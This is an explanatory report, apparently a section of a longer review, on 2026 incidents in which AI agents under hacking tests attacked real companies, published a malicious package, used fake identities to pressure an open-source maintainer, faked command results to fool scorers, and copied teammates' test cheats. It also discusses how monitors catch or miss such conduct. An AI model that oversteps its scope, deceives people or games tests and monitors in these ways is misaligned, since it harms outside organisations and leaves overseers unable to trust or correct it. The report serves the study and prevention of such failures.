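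### Whether the current safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents regained internet access three days before the breach and wrote openly about what they were doing. The company already had such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

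However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve the monitors for its investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident overstates how well it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's report also doesn't give the rate of false alerts, which will determine whether staff can follow the 30-minute rule. If the system watched 20,000 runs and wrongly raised a serious alert on 1% of them, staff would have to deal with 200 false alerts, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take ten hours. With too many false alerts, staff may stop checking them carefully or ask to relax the rule.

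Agents also tampered with the records a monitor might use. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked the result of a command or hidden what they ran. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded the false results. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would still have had good evidence, while one that saw only commands and their results would have been easier to fool.

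OpenAI also says its agents can be much less likely to attack out-of-scope systems with the settings it uses for customers. After the incident, it built a new test and gave agents the instructions and supporting software from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce their tendency to attack such systems to less than 1% of its level with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for research models.

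This figure is relative to the earlier level, so its importance depends on how high that level was. For example, if 20% of agents had attacked such systems before, up to 0.2% still would. That is up to 40 out of 20,000 agents, and at Hugging Face a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. A test of agents working separately would miss that effect.

The full set of customer safeguards could not have protected this test, because OpenAI's filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself as unsafe. The result is therefore more reassuring about customers' agents than about future tests of hacking ability, which need a sandbox that can contain a model without those filters.

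METR's investigation does not settle either claim. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and planned repairs, and its investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their evidence is strongest on what the agents wrote and how they worked together, where they could trace individual messages to the agents that sent them.

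## The Claude models that attacked real companies during tests

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to get out of their sandboxes. In four other incidents in 2026, agents running on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, broke into real companies through an internet connection that was open by mistake, although their prompts had stated that there was no connection. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models had not "escaped" from anything.

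Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. On 30 July, it described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and attributed them mainly to a faulty set-up. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly.

### The stated boundary and the real one

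Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI developers, made all four capture-the-flag exercises. Each gave the agent a fictional target to break into. Anthropic, like OpenAI, ran its models without the usual filters on hacking.

Every prompt stated that the agent had no internet access. The agents did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the configuration, and neither noticed until July. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, so an agent that came across a new machine had only the false statement to go on, which implied that everything it could reach belonged to the exercise.

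In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its test partners to write boundaries as instructions instead of claims. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, while the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

### Three break-ins

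In four runs in April or later, Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it looked further and found the real company's website. It then downloaded user records and deleted one user's account. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the test.

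An internal research model, about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was attacking a practice machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it across roughly 9,000 targets, decided that the neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's system. More than 400 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

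The earliest case dates from January 2026 and involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit, but the quit command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it used up its computing allowance.

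### How a package reached a firm the model had never heard of

Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It planned to break into its fictional target through a software package that the target's staff were supposed to install, so it set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It took about 1,300 actions trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a step in the registration.

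The package stayed online for just under an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically download new packages to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked credentials while running the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

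The attack went from the agent to PyPI, then to the scanner, and then to the database. Like the payroll server in the earlier example, the scanner opened the connection itself and ran what it received, so the agent needed no direct link to the company. When Mythos 5 published the package, it did not know the company existed. The package reached the scanner automatically, much as NotPetya spread, but the agent had to make a further decision to enter the database.

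### The search for more cases

Nobody noticed the break-ins for weeks or months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected them, and Anthropic did not find the January case until August.

The July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that had attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor measure of how often an agent would attack if it had the chance, because the search included every run that might have had internet access. The search also relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and missed some. Staff came across the January case while gathering transcripts for METR.

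Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that no similar case remains in those records, although a Claude model may miss some of the same problems as the models it is reviewing.

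### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It argued that the prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined, was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real company.

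A prompt that falsely says an agent is in a simulation can excuse the agent's mistake for a while. Suppose the agent expects such statements to be true 99 times in 100, so the odds that it is on the real internet are 1 to 99. If it then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to about 50%, and a third raises it to about 91%.

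The July argument holds for the first surprise or two, but the agents saw many more. It holds for more of them if the surprises are not independent, since a good enough copy of the internet would produce them all. The internal research model settled on that theory.

In September, Anthropic named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm to finish a task. The company also said that its earlier claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had based them only on what the models wrote.

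### Replaying the decisions

The main new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, usually after editing what it has just seen, and count how often it takes the same action. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, signs that the target is real should make it stop.

Adding signs of the real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

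Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so a registration record for a years-old business made almost no difference. It acted against the company in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read information without changing anything. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

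The replays also made it less reassuring that the internal research model had stopped. When restarted at the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 49% chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹²) and a 94% chance within 500. But if its decisions depend heavily on what it has already decided, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

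This model was much more likely to give up when it had an approved way to do so. Researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, then replayed the moment when it found its target gone. It quit within four turns in every replay.

Reminding Mythos 5 of its scope worked, but the reminder became less effective within a few turns. Researchers inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. An operator who states the scope once, at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more, may therefore get much less protection than a short test suggests.

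### How much the replays prove

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original agent's actions, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the original agent had clearly said so for only about 1%. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies did not see the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. A careful reader who had seen that context would also have been slower to call the systems real.

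The changes in the agent's answers over time are harder to excuse. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, it said yes in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published, the figure was near zero, although the evidence for real effects had grown stronger. The figure later jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the agent's record of its earlier work, which suggests that the agent's past activity was shaping its answers.

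Mythos 5 was also reckless even if its own estimate of the risk was right. When researchers asked for the chance that its target was real, its estimate was 5%, which it lowered to 1–2% when they asked why it was going ahead anyway. Few security testers would attack a system that had a 5% chance of belonging to someone outside the test.

The replays have several weaknesses. They start partway through, so a model may be continuing a course already set by the transcript. In the longer replays, another Claude model invents the responses to the tested model's actions, and AI graders classify most of the results. Comparisons between edited and unedited versions of the same transcript are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs of doubts they had not written down, but considers the evidence only weakly suggestive.

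### A choice made in training

Anthropic found no single cause for the bias. Much of a model's training takes place in simulations, which may incline it to assume it is in one when it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. Those websites were simulated, but the same habit is dangerous when the systems are real.

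The company had also prepared training tasks in which the model faced a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the second version, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

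### Testing newer models in simulation

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them. An AI auditor simulates the model's environment and tries to elicit bad behaviour. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lies outside the stated scope, and researchers count the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside company or deceiving a person. In the sandbox version, the model has an ordinary programming task that it can't finish without crossing a boundary.

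| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the capture-the-flag exercise they do no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both of which attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 looks like an exception in that exercise rather than the worst point of a steady trend. The sandbox results improve more consistently.

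The absolute rates are hard to interpret. They are probably higher than in a fixed test, because the auditor is trying to provoke the model. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Whether they would behave better on the real internet depends on whether they would recognise that it was real.

The UK AI Security Institute had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often realise they are in a test.

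Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's finding that rewards for cheating contributed to the original attack.

### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic ran its existing safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three almost immediately, because the instructions openly asked for hacking. These filters cannot protect a hacking test, however, because they would block the test itself.

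A different safeguard checks each action before Claude's coding product carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to stop both attacks. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that attack looked much like a normal exercise.

The monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the worst incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, it caught the internal research model's attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

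Agents at OpenAI had faked some results while writing openly about their plans, so a monitor needed to read their reasoning. The Mythos 5 case supports adding a second monitor that cannot see the reasoning, and raising an alert if either one flags a problem. This setup would produce more false alarms, and it would still come too late to prevent harm if it only examined finished transcripts.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a monitor for agents that try to leave their sandbox or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably catches the attacks in these transcripts, but Anthropic already knew what to look for when it added the monitor, as OpenAI did when it improved its own monitoring.

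### Meta, Google and ordinary web tasks

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported the Google case in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces breaches at three labs to a single test vendor and calls this a supply-chain problem more than a series of separate model failures. A shared vendor explains how one kind of mistake could open several companies' tests to the internet, but not what the models did with that access.

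Agents also went out of scope in ordinary work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassing restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It rated the cases as far less severe than the four break-ins and their effects as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

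### Mythos 5.2 and the outside reviews

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, shows more awareness of being tested than the company's other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that an internal sense of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audits of the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. The usual worry is that it behaves better, but in the simulated capture-the-flag exercises, models did the most harm when they thought nothing was real.

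METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers would get the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as employees for safety reviews.

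METR's other recent work on Anthropic's models does not cover the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the company's August report and did not have the level of access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) also tested how well it could do AI research, and found it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. In August, METR reported that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

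### Whether a model's own judgement can serve as a boundary

A model's judgement is useful as a second barrier. If 1% of sandboxes had an accidental opening, 100 agents would find one in 10,000 runs. If those agents behaved as they did in Anthropic's simulated sandbox test, about 59 would try to go through the opening if they ran on Mythos 5, compared with about 15 on Opus 5. Judgement can also help in cases that nobody thought to list, such as a real company with the same name as a fictional one.

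This calculation assumes that the sandbox and the model's judgement fail independently, but in these incidents one mistake undermined both. The operators wrongly believed that the network was closed, so they left it open and told the models it was closed. A limit on the network itself would not have depended on what the models believed.

Another argument against relying on a model's judgement is that different models needed different warnings. Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it had no permission, but not when it saw more proof that the company was real. Mythos 5 ignored strong hints and obeyed only an explicit statement. Operators can't know in advance which warning a new model will respond to. The scope reminder also stopped working within a few turns.

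Anthropic still wants its models to behave well when other barriers fail, but agrees that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Models also need a way to act on good judgement. The early version of Opus 4.6 correctly concluded that its task was impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the software kept it running.

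## The UK AI Security Institute's incident and its rebuilt test environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas the Claude models that attacked real companies had it by mistake. In July 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access to try to trick real people into accepting or running malicious code. No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to, and none tried to attack AISI's own systems.

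### The test and its results

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on one of them, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made a total of 122 runs inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' filters on hacking and allowed open internet access to measure the most the models could do. The open access was also meant to let agents download tools. Anthropic notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

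Staff later found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, partly because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. The other five models never went out of scope, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so this is limited evidence that they would stay in scope. A model that went out of scope 28% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of staying in scope for nine runs.

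### The attempt on an open-source project

Most of the actions came from one agent, running on Mythos 5, that made a sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. If the project's maintainers had accepted the change, people who installed the software could have run the malicious code, much as M.E.Doc's customers ran NotPetya.

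The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It tried to leave hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment meant for untrusted files.

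AISI found no resulting harm, but said that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. If maintainers catch 90% of malicious proposals, the chance that they catch all of ten separate ones is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The agents could therefore reach one another indirectly through GitHub, as agents at OpenAI had through the package store. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agent had contacted.

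### Three days to notice and an hour to contain

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency.

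The one-hour response was fast, but the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July. Detecting the first action as it happened could have ended the activity up to three days earlier, while halving the response time would have ended it only 30 minutes earlier.

The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor, which is conspicuous. AISI expected its agents to connect to the internet, so ordinary traffic to GitHub might have looked like a tool download. Without Tor, the activity could have gone on longer.

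### Why the agents went out of scope

In some runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within scope. OpenAI's agents also looked for other routes when given tasks they could not complete. But in other AISI runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Fixing the prompts would probably have reduced the problem without ending it.

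AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, or that they should leave real people alone. It had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such instructions. However, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be right if the prompts differed between runs, in which case a written prohibition failed to prevent the model's actions in at least one run.

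AISI had also had a warning from an earlier cyber test, which another misconfiguration had made impossible to complete. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, a week before the alert, describes how the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI strengthened those systems, but the cyber ranges still had open internet access in late July. AISI now says that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

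Outside researchers disagree about how much the models are to blame. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident, and worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Developers stand to gain billions by preventing this but have not managed to, which suggests the problem is hard to fix.

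Mitchell is right that AISI's choices made the incident possible. But the challenge was to break into a practice network, not to deceive a stranger on GitHub. The set-up alone also cannot explain why agents stayed in scope in the other 112 runs.

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Its researchers then ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An honest mistake about the setting therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. The researchers saw similar but less prominent results in other companies' models, which supports Hobbhahn's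 view.

### The rebuilt test environment

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its repairs, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most testing. The repairs cover network access, live monitoring, test design, and how AISI makes decisions about risk.

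Network restrictions are the layer of protection that would have made the most difference in July. AISI committed to fine-grained controls, which allow some connections and refuse others, and staff must now justify giving a test any internet access. AISI had already been using such controls in all its tests except the cyber ranges. If the agents could only have downloaded tools from approved places, they could not have created fake accounts, messaged anyone or left material for later agents, whatever they believed about their targets.

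A list of approved websites would not be enough, because GitHub hosts many of the tools an agent might need and is also where the agent approached the maintainer. AISI has to either allow downloads from GitHub while blocking posts, or copy the tools to its own server. That server would be a shared service and would need the protection that OpenAI's package store lacked.

Live monitoring can flag or block an out-of-scope action during a run. In July, it might have stopped the agent when it created its first fake identity, before the maintainer had seen anything. It might also have caught the messages to other agents, which were public and openly offered to collaborate.

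AISI has also changed how it designs tests. It planned extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. One check is to run a known solution before the test starts, although this would miss a prompt that wrongly describes a working task. In July, such checks could have prevented the misconfigured prompts but not the attacks by agents that had what they needed. Against those attacks, it is more useful to assume, as AISI now does, that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance what it could then do.

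The last change concerns who decides that a risk is acceptable, and when. In July, AISI was applying a decision about internet access that it had made for weaker models. A rule to revisit such decisions for each new model, or after any security alert, would have forced a review before the 122 runs began. The rule would help only if reviewers were willing to delay a test.

AISI describes more work to come on the rebuilt environment, and its announcement covered most but not all testing. In August, it warned that no organisation's defences stay sufficient indefinitely. Its October follow-up, AISI (2026), sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by building offline environments for training and testing its models, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

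### How much a live monitor can assure

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked down their tests quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. AISI's timeline fits this argument, since staff could stop the agents much faster than they could detect a problem.

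The monitor is commonly a second AI model that compares the agent's proposed action, and often its written reasoning, with the scope of the task. If the action looks suspicious enough, the system blocks it, pauses the run or alerts a person. In a hacking test, nearly every legitimate action looks like an attack, so the monitor has to judge whose system or account the action would affect.

Suppose a monitor catches each out-of-scope action 75% of the time. The attack on the open-source project included at least four such actions: creating identities, proposing the code, pressing the maintainer and editing the record. If the monitor's mistakes were independent, the chance of missing all four would be 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But a monitor that accepts the agent's claim that the maintainer is fictional may accept it every time, and the chance of missing the whole attack would then be close to 25%.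 Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those Mythos 5 gave could make monitoring harder.

False alarms are also a problem, because an interruption can spoil the measurement. If a run has 1,000 legitimate actions and the monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, only about 37% of runs (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) finish without a wrong block. AISI could ask a person to review each flagged action instead, but people tire of such requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding product approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This loss of attention is a weakness of human review, though the approval rate alone is little evidence of it, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

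It is also hard to measure how often a monitor misses something. For its study of cheating, AISI built a monitor that read whole transcripts. It estimated the monitor's miss rate by testing it on examples that people had already found. This test leaves out cases that neither people nor the monitor can recognise, so AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, can give a rough estimate of how many cases both human reviewers and the monitor missed. Suppose the reviewers find 20 cases in a set of transcripts, and the monitor, working separately, finds 30, including 15 of those 20. The monitor caught 75% of the cases the reviewers found. If it catches 75% of all cases, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. The reviewers and the monitor found 35 between them, so both missed about five. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the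 same well-hidden cases, which is likely when an agent has tried to make its activity look harmless.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Every model in AISI's cheating study tried to cheat at least some of the time, and when asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning either. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI expected.

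### What a test loses without the internet

AISI had reason to accept the risk of open access, because a human attacker can look things up and download tools, and an agent that cannot may look less dangerous than it is. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved from public capture-the-flag exercises to its own ranges because these exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

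*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. AISI has similarly found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability.

One missing tool can greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten stages and an agent with internet access has a 95% chance of completing each. It finishes the whole attack about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the lack of one tool lowers its chance at a single stage to 50%, its chance of finishing the attack falls to about 32%. A developer who saw only the second result might release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

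Testers can recover much of this by putting copies of common tools and reference pages inside the sandbox. They can't anticipate everything an agent would look for, so the results will still be somewhat understated. But AISI says it gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The most serious out-of-scope actions in July involved posting material and sending messages, and blocking those would have made the test only slightly less realistic.

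The loss is greater when a test measures how well an agent can deceive people, because the test needs someone to deceive. Simulated people can stand in for real ones, but an agent may recognise the simulation. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had named the organisation testing it and identified one of the human operators, despite AISI's initial precautions.

AISI now tests for this kind of attack in simulation. In September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated, which a developer could take to mean that it knew nobody was at risk. Their results with Mythos 5 support this, because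 the model concluded on invalid grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and it had acted in much the same way when the maintainer was real.

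## How faults and cheating spread between AI agents, and how to contain them

Once one of OpenAI's agents had shown that the attack on Hugging Face worked, most of the others on the message board joined in. They may have been copying it, or they may have had similar impossible tasks and reached the same conclusion on their own. Nobody controlled what each agent read, so we can't tell from the incident which explanation is right. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated the two explanations with 17 experiments on a milder offence, cheating on a programming test.

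### A test that correct code fails

Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer. For example, a test might require a function to return 30 for the number of days in February 2024, so correct code, which returns 29, would fail.

The instructions prohibited agents from changing or bypassing the tests, or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why, though it could also submit correct code and accept the failure. Cheating meant breaking the rules to pass the faulty test, for example by adding a line that returned 30 for that one input. A program flagged suspected cheats, which language models then checked without knowing which condition the agent had been in.

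Vaid fixed each experiment's design, sample size and predictions in advance. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round played, so there were fewer separate agents. The agents ran on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but 80% ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are for Luna unless otherwise noted.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they shared a file of their teammates' code from the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so a successful cheat always got the label.

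In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

Once the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the files came from live teammates. If a problem was especially tempting, an agent working on it was more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat anyway. Vaid removed this difficulty in another experiment by choosing how many accepted cheats each file contained:

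| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures are strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Seeing one cheat raised Luna's cheating rate by 52 percentage points, a large effect but much smaller than the 90-point gap in the live teams. The Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

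### Permission or method

An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that the system tolerates cheating, and it gives them working code to copy. If they cheat mainly because it seems tolerated, labelling cheats correctly should stop the spread. If they cheat mainly because they can copy the code, someone has to hide the code from them.

The "accepted" label affects how often agents copy the cheat. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. In a small open model, a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was allowed gave a higher score when the cheat had an "accepted" label than when it had none, but the margins of error overlapped.

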